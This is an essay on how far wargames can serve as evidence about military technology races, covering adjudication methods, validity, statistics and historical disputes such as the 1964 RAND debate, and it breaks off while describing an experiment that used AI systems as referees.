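# Wargames and Scenario Exercises as Evidence about Military Technology Races

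## What is a wargame, and what is it asked to show about a technology race?

A wargame is a model of conflict in which people make the decisions and no real troops, ships or aircraft take part. Armies have used such games since 1824, when Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard Artillery showed his chief of staff how to rehearse battles on a map. Wargames now range from an afternoon with a few people around a table to events like the US Navy's May 2022 logistics game, which had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations.

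News reports also cite wargames to describe the toll of a war over Taiwan, or to argue that the US Air Force needs new bombers to win one, and some members of Congress want games to become a regular part of the budget process, according to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023). So it matters what kind of event produced a result and what its organisers wanted from it.

Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), defined a wargame as a model of warfare that uses no real troops and in which events and the opposing players' decisions influence each other. The second half of the definition matters most, because it means that players' decisions change events and the players must then respond to those changes. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, judged this definition as good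 as any. Perla's looser 2007 version, which the Naval Postgraduate School presents alongside the original, drops the opposing sides and allows for a single human player.

A wargame differs from a computer simulation in having human players. The *Wargaming Handbook* of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, defines the term in steps. A model is a simplified picture of something, and a simulation is a model run over time. A simulation becomes a simulation game when at least two parties with human behaviour interact in it, and a wargame when those parties are in conflict. The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires that human decisions drive a wargame, so software that fights thousands of battles by itself does not qualify, even if it produces excellent data. Older usage was less strict. McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, the Naval War College's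 textbook, included games in which the computer made every choice after someone started it. An old report that "a wargame" showed something may therefore describe an event with no players.

A live exercise moves real forces. The participants' main task is usually to show that they can follow their training and procedures, whereas wargame players are free to try something unusual. The Bundeswehr acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between the two, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) calls the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres of the 1920s and 1930s "live wargames".

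Tabletop exercises are harder to classify. They are short, discussion-based games in which people in assigned roles respond to a scenario. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, treats them as one kind of wargame. Rubel does not think an event deserves the standing of a game if it consists only of talk and its only data are the participants' remarks. Insiders call such events BOGSATs, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". NATO's definition is broader and includes a guided discussion with no formal refereeing, provided that the players make decisions and face consequences. A practical test, which only some tabletop exercises pass, is whether anything the players chose changed the situation they faced next.

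In a wargame, the scenario is only the starting situation: the forces, the date, and the assumptions. A written scenario can continue the story to the end of the war, and the result may be shrewd, but one author chooses every move for both sides and faces no opponent trying to win. William McCarty Little, the officer who brought wargaming to the Naval War College, attributed the power of a game to the presence of such an opponent, "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

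### One turn of a game

The Naval War College set a problem in June 1895 that shows the mechanics of a wargame. The two sides are Blue, by convention the sponsor's own side, and Red, its opponent. Part of Red's fleet is in port at Halifax, and the other part is at sea, heading there. Red wins if the two parts join up before they meet Blue's fleet, and Blue wins if it catches the part at sea on its way. McHugh records this situation, but the moves below are invented.

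The game begins with a briefing. The staff who run it, known as control or the white cell, write a "general situation" containing what both sides would know. They also write a "special situation" for each side alone, listing its ships and supplies and what it has heard about the enemy. The two teams go to separate rooms.

Blue's players spread their cruisers across the approaches to Halifax and keep the battleships behind them. Red's players send one fast ship ahead to alert the port while their main body takes a long detour. Each team gives its written orders to the control staff without seeing the other team's.

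Control plots both sets of orders on a chart that only its own staff can see, and moves everything forward by six hours. The fast ship's track crosses the line of cruisers after dark. An umpire must decide whether anyone spots it, which is called adjudication, and may use rules, dice, a computer model or plain judgement. Say the rules give an even chance of a sighting and the die favours Blue.

Control then reports to the players, and what it withholds matters as much as what it tells them, so Red's players hear nothing. Warships in 1895 had no radio, so the cruiser has to steam to the flagship with its news. Blue's commander learns at the start of the second turn that a single enemy ship was in a certain place four hours ago.

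The second turn begins from there. Blue can chase a stale sighting, which opens a gap in the line, or hold the line and let the messenger through. If Blue's players had kept the whole fleet together outside the harbour, no cruiser would have seen anything and they would now face a different problem. This is the loop in Perla's definition, and it has the elements that NATO Allied Command Transformation considers essential: players make decisions, friction hinders them (here an opponent, darkness and slow news), and they face the consequences. A run is one complete playing of the game, which ends when one side meets its goal or the director stops play.

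Everything so far was free play, in which each side may make any move that its forces and the rules allow. Control can also script a game by fixing moves or outcomes, in advance or during play, whatever the players decide. For example, the director may want the students to practise a fleet battle, which Red would prevent by slipping into Halifax on the second turn. To ensure the battle happens, Control might rule that the fleets meet at dawn whatever their orders were, or instruct Red beforehand to steer straight at Blue.

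Directing events in a wargame is a legitimate practice. NATO's handbook lists scripted events among the ordinary ways of putting players under pressure, and notes that Red often works partly or wholly under the director's orders. McHugh describes games in which the control staff play the enemy themselves and do not try to win, because they are using the game to teach. But it would be a mistake to cite the dawn battle later as evidence of what would have happened off Halifax.

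### Four purposes

McHugh thought the ideal game would give commanders both experience in making decisions and information for making them, but he found that in practice it was better to aim for one or the other. The field still uses his distinction, but sponsors use games for four purposes: training, planning, persuasion and research.

A training game is meant to change its players, while a research, or analytical, game is meant to find out something its sponsor did not know. In the Ministry of Defence's design steps, the designer of a training game starts with the people who are to learn and the effects the game should have on them. The designer of an analytical game starts with the question, works out which data would bear on it, and writes down the assumptions made so far. The training steps do not include writing down assumptions.

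Planning games fall in between. A headquarters plays its own plan against a thinking opponent to see where it fails, which is useful even if nobody learns anything general about war. But the Bundeswehr admits that military planning staffs often settle on a course of action before they game it, so the game merely legitimises their choice.

Sponsors often use wargames to persuade, though this is the purpose they are least likely to advertise. According to Rubel, many US government organisations hold games so that a wide circle of interested parties will "buy into" a concept or doctrine. Games are good at this. In 1903 the US Navy still scattered its ships among distant stations to show the flag, and most of the officers who played a strategic game at the Naval War College that summer had never questioned the practice. By the end they unanimously favoured concentrating the fleet. According to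 an account that McHugh reprints, it then took many months of argument to convince the senior officers who had not attended. The players may well have been right about the fleet, but a game with a flawed premise could have persuaded them too. Organisations know how persuasive games can be, and the Hoover Institution reports that some have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome, or leaked the results when it helped their cause.

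A game that serves one of these purposes well can serve another poorly, even if it is well run. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, a class of small American warship, are sunk. The first is about the ship, so its umpires examine the ship's defences closely. The second is about how headquarters handle reports, so its umpires concentrate on the reports and treat a sinking mainly as something for the players to report. The second game could therefore be an excellent study of headquarters but worthless as a test of the ship, even though the two games together seem to show that the ship is vulnerable.

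Rubel also describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. That knowledge is solid, and it would be even if the imaginary disaster were wildly unrealistic.

### Three kinds of claim

A technology race is a sustained competition between rivals to develop and field military technology, with each reacting to the other. Two countries buying drones are in a race only if each buys them, or speeds up, because of what the other is building. A race can last for decades, while many wargames depict a single battle or campaign with weapons the designers have already handed out. Drawing conclusions about a race from such a game therefore takes further reasoning. People use games to support three different kinds of claim.

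A performance claim is a claim that a weapon or concept would work in battle. Suppose forty cheap drone boats sink most of an invasion fleet in a navy's wargame. If the programme office then tells its minister that the boats can stop a landing, it is making a performance claim.

A standing claim is a claim that one side is ahead of another. For example, a newspaper might report that Red has won the missile race because, in a game set in 2035, Blue ran out of interceptors while Red still had missiles to fire. Real examples tend to be less clear-cut. The Bundeswehr describes a series of games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held with the US military in 2014 and 2015. NATO had so few forces there that Russia would most likely have overrun them within days, and the alliance later reinforced the region. This finding is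 about who would win in one place with the troops then stationed there, and even if it is right, it doesn't establish which side had the better technology.

A behaviour claim is about what rivals will do, such as racing, striking first or agreeing to limits. For example, twenty teams might each play a government that has just learned its rival is a year away from a laser that can blind satellites. If fourteen teams speed up their own laser programmes and six propose a ban, a researcher might conclude that governments in this position would race.

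Pentagon officials were wary of the first two kinds when they spoke to GAO, the congressional auditor. They said that wargames are not predictive and do not show leaders which weapons to buy or how many, and that no single game should justify a major decision. Yet the same GAO review quotes joint planning guidance under which wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". It also cites a 2022 Marine Corps planning document in which games, exercises and other analysis underpin the service's choices about what to invest in and what to give up. The two positions are compatible if games are only one source among several. Becca Wasser, who heads the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Gordon (2023), in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, that people should be careful about relying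 on games alone to promote a concept or capability and should always pair the results with further research.

Wargames include human decisions, which simulations lack, so they seem better suited to supporting claims about behaviour than other claims. The Hoover Institution holds that games are mainly valuable for explaining why players chose as they did, and that they do not predict what will happen in a real crisis. Fourteen of twenty teams racing therefore does not imply a 70 per cent chance of a real race, and the reasons those fourteen gave may be more useful than the count.

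One run of a wargame can end up supporting all three claims. If Blue's drone boats sink Red's invasion fleet, a reader might conclude that the boats work, that Blue is ahead because Red has none, and that Red, seeing this, would attack before the boats entered service. The first claim rests largely on the hit probabilities written into the rules. The second also depends on which forces the designers gave each side and where they set the fight, and the third depends on who played Red.

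## How can the result of a game be evidence at all?

The people who run a wargame choose the forces, write the rules and invite the players, so they strongly influence the result. Rubel thinks they can still learn things about war that they did not put into the game themselves, though what they learn is weaker evidence than a measurement and much weaker than a proof.

Rubel counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world well enough to help someone solve a problem. Knowledge of what tends to follow from each option is predictive in the sense that a commander who has it will do better than one who guesses. But thousands of small accidents that no commander controls also shape a war, so a good decision can still end in defeat, and Rubel concludes that a game can never truly predict.

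### Hanley's five grades of indeterminacy

Rubel's argument rests on the work of John Hanley, who wrote the 1991 dissertation *On Wargaming*. Hanley sorted problems into five grades of indeterminacy, meaning what we do not know about the starting conditions or the effects of our actions.

- **No indeterminacy.** We know all the elements of the problem, and an engineer can calculate the answer.
- **Statistical indeterminacy.** We do not know the starting conditions but we do know their statistics. A navy hunting a submarine can work out from intelligence how likely it is to be in each patch of ocean, and search accordingly.
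- **Stochastic indeterminacy.** We may know the starting conditions, but chance affects what our actions lead to, as when a missile may hit or miss.
- **Strategic indeterminacy.** We know the starting conditions, but two or more players choose independently and their choices together decide the end state.
- **Structural indeterminacy.** We understand important parts of the problem so poorly that we cannot state it in any of the other ways. We may not know what the enemy's leaders believe, for instance, or how much time there will be to respond.

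War usually involves structural indeterminacy. Hanley calls problems with this feature weakly structured, and describes wargaming as a weakly structured tool that suits them but gives weakly structured answers. Engineers can be very confident in their calculations for a bridge, while a pollster who samples a population has to accept some error, and a game theorist's answer depends on how freely the opponent can choose. Rubel considers wargames less certain than all of these, because so many things that matter in war may be missing from the game. He calls the knowledge they give "indicative", meaning that at best it points to what could happen in a projected war and to possible links between causes and effects.

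Take the navy whose forty drone boats sink an invasion fleet in a game. Suppose in another run Red sends empty ferries ahead, and the boats are used up attacking them. The navy has learned of a possible countermeasure and why it might succeed, but not whether a real enemy would think of it or whether the real boats would also attack the ferries.

Some of what people learn from games is firmer than this. Rubel describes a joint game which revealed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. He calls this "usable intelligence", which could be used to change budgets. He also points to command and control games in which staffs pass reports and orders over actual communications equipment. Because the staff work is real even though the battle is simulated, analysts can treat data about the staff work much like data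 from an experiment. In both cases the organisers were studying something physically present in the game or set out in the services' own plans, so they did not have to imagine it.

### Game artifacts

A game artifact is a result caused by a defect in the game rather than by anything the game represents. Rubel's simplest example is an umpire who looks up an engagement in the wrong table of weapon effects. Every decision players make in response to the false outcome is also tainted.

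Rubel rejects excusing such errors as the "fog of war", even though real commanders also receive false information. If Blue misjudges where Red is because its scouts saw nothing, the mistake is part of the game and could happen at sea. But if a software fault shows a Red unit far from its true position, nobody should explain it afterwards as a clever Red deception, because neither the designers nor Red's players planned one.

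Players produce artifacts too, and these are harder to detect. Rubel says players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. They know the game ends after the last move, so they have no reason to save forces for the day after. In Cold War games, Blue's players commonly lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions. Red's players may lose interest and then decide carelessly if the control staff forbid them reasonable moves. Controllers rarely note such episodes at the time, which makes them almost impossible to find later.

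An artifact can determine the main conclusion of a large game. In 2000, the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put Blue on the brink of war, where it had to act very fast or suffer catastrophic casualties. The game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership to decide quickly, so Blue's commanders could strike first, and they won an overwhelming victory. The official report praised the computer networks that had made such fast command possible. But the networks would have helped Blue much less if its president had taken two days to decide. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership had behaved so unrealistically that the result could not support the report's praise.

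### The dispute at RAND

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued at RAND over whether games should count as research, in drafts they circulated internally. *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007) recounts the dispute. Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, had developed RAND's crisis games in the mid-1950s with some help from Jones. In these "free-form" games, teams play governments in a confrontation and describe their moves in ordinary prose, and the control staff judge what would probably follow.

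*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on a series of RAND games intended, among other things, to find common patterns of action and infer "military requirements in crises". Levine distrusted inferring requirements from a played crisis.

A Horse of Peas summarises his objections. One was that people who have lived through a scenario for several days may come to think it probable, although it is only one of many plausible stories and the others were not played. Another was that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenarios depart a long way from present events, and the players do not share the characteristics of the leaders they stand in for, so even the hypotheses a game produces may be biased.

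Levine's most serious charge was that if someone words a game result so that it could pass for an established finding about policy, there is a real risk that readers will take it for one. For example, a game report might state that Red withdrew after Blue moved bombers to a forward base, and officials who hear about it secondhand might take this as a finding that forward-based bombers make Red withdraw.

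Jones answered the charge about history by saying that a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, because quarrels such as those between Israel and the Arab states or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus were likely to last. He did not think such games were perfect for determining future forces and weapons, but he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war, and he knew of no other method in which he had even this limited confidence. Jones was right that those quarrels would last. His defence is weaker for a technology race, though, because the future equipment is what is in question, and a designer cannot find it in today's newspapers.

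The best defence of using players as stand-ins for real decision-makers came from Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games for senior officials at MIT. In a 1984 article that A Horse of Peas quotes, he argued that nobody had a satisfactory model of how governments make decisions about national security, so a researcher had to use either a crude model or the complex one in the heads of experienced professionals. This is a good reason to have American officials play the American government. It is a weaker reason to have them play Red, the adversary, although Bloomfield believed that a knowledgeable foreigner could often approximate the options a country's leaders would consider.

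Schelling's reply was more ambitious, because he named something only a game could do. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision that cannot see each other's planning and do not know everything the others have decided. This separation produces misunderstandings, dares, bargaining and intimidation. A single analyst or a team working together cannot produce them, because they already know what each side means by its moves.

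Schelling compared the problem to hiding a face in a picture. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find because he cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, a planner who thinks that a naval blockade sends an obvious message can check this only by trying it on people who have not been told what it is meant to convey. Schelling later gave the point its best-known form in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He wrote that a person, however rigorous his analysis or heroic his imagination, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

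This is a strong argument for playing games, and it holds despite much of what Levine said about ersatz people. An opponent need not resemble a Soviet leader to do something that Blue's planners had never considered. But the argument is about where ideas come from. Once a player has thought of sending ferries ahead of the invasion fleet, analysts still have to find out by other means whether the trick would work. A budget office could also still read a game report in the way Levine feared. Levine evidently thought the problem remained, because he had RAND publish the whole exchange in *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

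### Internal and external validity

Social scientists distinguish between the internal and external validity of a result. Internal validity is how sure we can be that the factor the designers changed caused a difference in results. External validity is how far a result holds outside the game.

Suppose the navy plays the same landing twice, once with the drone boats and once without, and Blue wins only when it has them. Internal validity is poor if different people commanded Blue the second time, since they may have been worse commanders. The usual remedy is to hold everything else constant, play many times and assign players to the two versions at random. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe a RAND game they designed with this in mind, so that researchers could change key variables and "rerun" it.

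Human players make it difficult to compare one game with another. Jones wrote in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), after about thirty years of working with games, that players who return for a series inevitably learn from each game, which biases the later ones. New players bring different ideas with them, which makes mechanical comparison impossible. He thought this mattered little if researchers were interested in the problems players ran into rather than the outcomes. Edward Parson, who studied games about environmental policy, judged in 1996 that complex games were unsuitable for most experiments because nobody could repeat them under controlled conditions.

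Good internal validity does not ensure external validity. An experiment with a hundred randomly assigned groups of students could establish beyond reasonable doubt that having drone boats makes students in this game more willing to fight. It would not show whether admirals would react the same way, or whether anyone would with real ships at risk. Researchers who run games as experiments also accept a tradeoff between the two kinds of validity, because a game simple enough to play a hundred times has to leave out much of what makes war complicated.

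### What one run can show

A single run of a game can show that something is possible. If the navy's doctrine states that no fleet could get through the strait unseen, and Red's players get one through using moves that the rules allow and a real enemy could make, there is reason to doubt the doctrine. *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a RAND commentary by Yuna Huh Wong, argues that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because there are too many variables and nobody can be confident that what happens in a game applies to reality. But it says that a believable sequence of events that contradicts the theory may show that the theory is wrong. How much weight this deserves depends on the game's mechanics and on how well people played.

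One run of a game cannot show how often something happens. Wong points out that the same people can play the same game again and get a different result, for reasons that are hard to understand. Rubel describes a board game at the Naval War College in which a small Red force heavily damaged a larger Blue fleet. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it scored five hits in a row, against odds of about 3,000 to 1. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. The result would have been easy to recognise as a fluke over a thousand runs, but most wargames are played only once.

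Rubel concludes that analysts can combine what they learn from several games into a fuller picture of a problem, as long as they attach no significance to how many times something happened. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, thinks this is too strict. Games differ from one another, and players do things they would not do in war. But historians' case studies also differ from one another, and people in psychology experiments also behave artificially, yet social scientists test theories with both. Murphy thinks the critics are asking for proof, which no science provides. A test gives some evidence for or against a hypothesis, and researchers should combine it with their other evidence.

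### How far one win should move a belief

Murphy's position can be stated precisely in terms of probability. A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two likelihoods measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the navy thinks its drone boats have a 50 per cent chance of working in battle. In its game, Blue wins 80 per cent of runs if the boats work. If they do not, Blue still wins 40 per cent, because it has other weapons. The navy plays once, and Blue wins.

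Now imagine 100 navies in the same position. The boats work for 50 of them, and 40 of these see Blue win. The boats do not work for the other 50, of which 20 see Blue win anyway. So 60 navies see a win, and the boats work for 40 of those 60, or 67 per cent. In symbols:

P(works | win) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The win should therefore raise the navy's belief that the boats work from 50 to 67 per cent, which still leaves a one in three chance that they do not. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent should move only to 18 per cent. A defeat would have been more informative, since it would have lowered the navy's belief from 50 to 25 per cent.

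This reasoning depends on the gap between 80 and 40 per cent, but in practice nobody knows either figure, and the gap may not exist. Suppose the designers copied the boats' hit probability from the manufacturer's brochure, and nothing else in the game depends on whether the brochure is right. Blue will then win just as often whether the real boats work or not, so even after a hundred victories the navy should still put the chance that they work at 50 per cent. A game can be evidence about the boats' performance only if it includes information about the real boats, such as data from sea trials, or if they have a weakness that a clever Red player could discover and exploit. Interventions by the control staff can also change both percentages.

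The choice of players matters for the same reason. Wong observes that sponsors developing a concept do not usually invite people hostile to it. If nobody in the room wants to find the boats' weakness, Blue's chance of winning with bad boats rises towards its chance with good ones, so a win is weaker evidence that the boats are good.

### How many runs are enough

Playing more often helps, but more slowly than people tend to expect. Suppose Blue loses all of five runs. If its true win rate were 45 per cent, it would still lose five independent runs in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians conventionally rule out only win rates that would make the observed result rarer than this, so five straight defeats leave open any rate up to about 45 per cent. After 24 straight defeats, the limit falls to about 12 per cent. Getting it down to 5 per cent would take 59 straight defeats,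 far more runs than is practical for a large professional game.

Claims about behaviour need the same caution. When fourteen of twenty teams speed up their laser programmes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate among such teams is about 46 to 88 per cent.

Counting decisions may not be the best way to judge them. Ellison and Shepherd (2024), in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?*, argue that neither success nor consistency is a good test of players' decisions. Success may depend on dice, and different people naturally bring different ideas to the same situation. Ellison and Shepherd would instead judge a decision by whether it faithfully reflects how the player understood the problem. They admit that this is hard to establish, because two players can reach the same decision by different reasoning.

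All the calculations above assume that the runs are independent, but they seldom are. Rubel describes a large military organisation that tried to pool the results of many games by weighting each finding by how often it came up. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same experts kept being invited, so a favourite idea that one officer repeated at six games could count as six findings.

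Statisticians can correct for this kind of overlap if they know how strong it is. Suppose the 24 defeats came from four groups of players that each played six times, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5, or 3.5. The 24 runs then count as about seven independent ones, and the upper limit on Blue's win rate rises from 12 per cent to roughly 35 per cent.

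Repeating the game doesn't correct a mistake that all the runs share. If every umpire used a table that gave Red's guns twice their true range, more runs would only give a more precise estimate of Blue's chances against guns with that false range.

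## How do referees decide outcomes, and how much depends on them?

An error in the tables that umpires use to settle combat can spoil every run of a game, so it matters who writes the tables and who may depart from them. In the Prussian game of the 1820s, umpires used data tables, dice and calculated odds, according to Brynen in *Virtual paradox*. Curry (2020) recounts in *Professional Wargaming* that the rules came from close study of recent battles and that umpires needed a lot of preparation to apply them. Around 1870, the Prussian officer Verdy du Vernois dropped many of the formal rules and relied on umpires with recent combat experience. This made games faster, so the army could hold them more often. Both approaches are still used, now called rigid and free adjudication, and most other methods fall between them.

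### From dice tables to debate

Under rigid adjudication, the umpire finds the rule for an engagement, works out the odds, rolls the dice and applies the result, even if it seems unlikely. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that many hobby wargames work this way and so need no referee. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Major Tom Mouat, who commands the British Defence Academy's wargaming school, gives the example of a marksman who hits by rolling 8 or less on a ten-sided die. Short range raises that number by one, while cover and movement each lower it by one, so the marksman needs 7 or less to hit a moving enemy behind cover at short range. For a clash between whole units, the umpire typically compares the two sides' strengths, picks the matching column of a combat results table, and rolls to find the row.

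Fixed rules can preserve a mistake for years. The British War Office's 1896 rules advised umpires that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade had shown otherwise. But Curry could find the mistake more than a century later because it was in print, whereas an umpire's private opinion would not have been recorded.

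Under free adjudication, the umpire reads both sides' orders, considers what he knows about war, and announces what happened. A large game needs a team of experts for this. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College, describes the work in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a 2022 forum at the college. In one of the college's games, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 separate orders per move. The experts had to put them in sequence, work out where Blue and Red would meet, decide the results, and write reports for each side.

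The college's games usually allow about two hours for adjudication when there are two moves a day, and sorting the orders can take a third of that time. A single umpire with two hours for 683 orders would have about ten seconds for each. The experts therefore have to divide up the orders, so different people rule on different parts of the same war. Pellegrino points out that they are still applying rules, but the rules are in their heads and vary from one expert to the next.

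In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the result the rules give but may change it. The Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, in which student officers repeatedly game a war with a powerful rival in the Pacific, uses this method. Its tables draw on trials, exercises, real operations, intelligence and campaign studies, and also on a book of assessments from the programme's earlier games. This last source is a risk because, if an umpire once had to guess how often a missile gets through, users of the tables could mistake that guess for data a few years later.

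A computer model is a form of rigid adjudication that is much faster but harder for players to inspect. US military analysts, for example, use STORM to simulate whole campaigns. For ground combat, they first run a more detailed model of an imaginary 48-hour battle and record which weapons destroyed what. They turn the results into coefficients that STORM uses to calculate losses and ammunition use in other battles. STORM can simulate 30 days of ground fighting in seconds, but any error in the detailed model carries over into all of these calculations. Naval War College staff, writing in War on the Rocks, see many benefits in new technology but say it does not necessarily make a game more rigorous.

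Matrix games use argument instead of tables. A player proposes an action and gives several reasons why it would succeed, the other players give reasons why it would not, and a short discussion leads to a ruling. Suppose Blue wants to persuade an ally to stop selling Red the mirrors for a laser that can blind satellites. Blue argues that the ally depends on Blue for protection and that Red has no other supplier. Red replies that the ally's mirror manufacturer would lose its best customer.

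The umpire may simply rule on whether the ally agrees. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes another procedure, which Mouat usually prefers for professional games. Participants privately write down their estimates of the chance of success, then reveal them all at once. Groups of under about twenty use the median, so that one extreme estimate cannot swing the result. If five people write 30, 40, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the median is 40, and the ally agrees on a roll of 40 or less out of 100. The spread of the estimates is also worth recording because it shows how much the participants disagreed. Under either procedure, the ruling reflects what the people in the room found persuasive, which may differ from what would persuade the ally.

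### One number in a missile battle

Imagine that 60 accurate missiles attack a fleet of 16 ships, and that two hits sink a ship. The umpire decides that each ship can shoot down three missiles. The fleet therefore stops 48, the other 12 get through, and six ships sink. As a formula:

ships lost = (missiles − ships × interceptions per ship) / hits needed to sink a ship

The umpire could reasonably have picked a different number of interceptions:

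| Missiles each ship shoots down | Missiles the fleet stops | Missiles that get through | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 28 | 14 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| 3.5 on average | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | all 60 | 0 | 0 |

If each ship intercepts four missiles, the sponsor will hear that the defence works. If each intercepts only two, the fleet loses almost all its ships, even though every player made the same decisions. The fleet loses no ships when each stops an average of at least 3.75 missiles. Below that, it loses two more ships for every 0.25 drop in the average.

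The umpire also makes less obvious choices, such as the formula's assumption that the missiles that get through strike in pairs. If 12 missiles hit 12 different ships, no ship would sink. If they hit ships at random, about three would sink on average.

Umpires can ask operational analysts for help, and the Ministry of Defence says that the analysts typically offer a best, a worst and a most likely case. For a fleet of sixteen ships, those might be losses of none, fourteen and six. An umpire who wants to avoid extremes will choose six. The ministry calls this moderation and warns that it can easily hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance and bad luck. The players would plan their next move with ten ships, and the game would not test what they would do with only two.

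An umpire can look up how an old weapon performed in past wars, but a new weapon has no such record. Its developers can test it only against targets they believe resemble the enemy's missiles, and the enemy has good reason to hide how those missiles behave. Secrecy on the umpire's own side adds to the problem. Craig Koerner of the Halsey programme told the forum that its games run at the Secret level, while more accurate information about enemy capabilities may exist at higher classification levels.

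The Naval War College's 1936 rules did not include Japan's Long Lance torpedo. A version introduced that year had a range of 20,000 metres, comparable to that of a cruiser's guns. The Americans did not realise this until 1943, and at first they attributed the hits on their cruisers to submarines lying in wait. Curry blames a failure of intelligence, since the College could not write rules for a weapon it had never heard of. But an officer who used those rules to judge which navy was ahead would still have been wrong about fighting between surface ships.

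The number of interceptions also depends on things that are hard to measure even in principle. A ship's crew can shoot down three missiles, for example, only if someone warns them in time. Koerner considers the effects of weapons easier to judge than those of surveillance and of attempts to blind it. Headquarters staff may also be so overloaded that they overlook a vulnerable unit, which he called "incredibly hard to model".

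In a technology race, the umpire knows least about the newest weapons, which are often the ones the sponsor is asking about. Disputes over rulings on these weapons can continue long after the game ends, as happened over ship losses in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

### The referee as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, thinks that an umpire who has to invent answers becomes the most powerful player in the game. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011) starts with ordinary battles of attrition, in which the umpire uses physics and the statistics of many small engagements to work out what could happen. The umpire then either rolls dice to decide what did happen or chooses the outcome that gives the players the problem the sponsor wants to study.

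When a game covers a new kind of problem, the knowledge needed to judge outcomes does not exist. Downes-Martin's example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which he suggests has never happened. The umpires have to decide what could happen and then what does happen, but they know no more about it than the players. If they do have better experts, he asks, why aren't those experts playing? The umpires also choose what each side hears. They therefore make up the rules as the game proceeds, "from a position of ignorance" as he puts it, while everyone treats them as neutral.

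Downes-Martin adds that the people involved are unlikely to notice. He cites psychological research in which the least competent people greatly overrated themselves, and other work suggesting that older, experienced people are overconfident about events they cannot control. Sponsors tend to invite older, experienced people to referee important games. The worry is plausible, but the research was not about referees, so it does not show how often their rulings are wrong.

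In the published version, *Adjudication* (2013), Downes-Martin limits his argument to games that explore new problems. He excludes games that teach officers about situations the field already understands, where the umpire can draw on known facts, such as how long it takes to refuel a tank battalion, rather than invent outcomes.

A Cold War game that the political scientist Reid Pauly described at the 2022 forum shows how a referee can affect evidence about players' behaviour. Pauly studied the records of old games and found that senior American officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few games with a nuclear strike, the Red players had written an order for a pre-emptive attack as a contingency, but never had the chance to give it themselves. A participant at the forum suggested that the control team should have asked them first, because drafting such an order is much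 easier than giving it. A researcher who counts nuclear strikes across games would record this one as Red's choice, though it may owe as much to how the control team handled the order.

One of the two remedies Downes-Martin proposes is to treat the umpires as players, by recording their decisions and reasons and analysing them along with everyone else's. This takes little effort, and it would have helped in Pauly's example.

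The other is to study players' beliefs instead of their decisions. People cannot reliably tell how they would have acted with different information, so he does not trust their moves in a game to predict their moves in a war. But beliefs tend to survive even contradictory evidence, so he expects players to carry them from the game into real life. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the college took this approach. Analysts compared the message each side meant to send with the message its opponent received, and the response it wanted with the one it got.

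This second remedy is more open to doubt. A player who orders a strike is acting in the situation before him, though with nothing real at stake, rather than predicting how he would act in another. Downes-Martin himself presents it as a hypothesis that beliefs carry over, and he acknowledges that people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable.

### Judging the same moves again

The Naval War College's experts often disagree, and Pellegrino calls their arguments "SME-on-SME violence" (SME stands for subject matter expert). Players who receive a surprising report conclude that the umpires are incompetent, and some stop taking the game seriously. A researcher can only learn how many rulings would change under a different referee by giving the same moves to different referees.

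Epstein tested how much outcomes depend on the referee, using AI systems as the referees. He took 378 moves from nine scripted games about the aftermath of an AI security incident. For each move, the player had stated a chance of success and listed arguments for and against. The referee used these to set a target for a roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only how the referee set the target, so any change in the outcome came from the referee.

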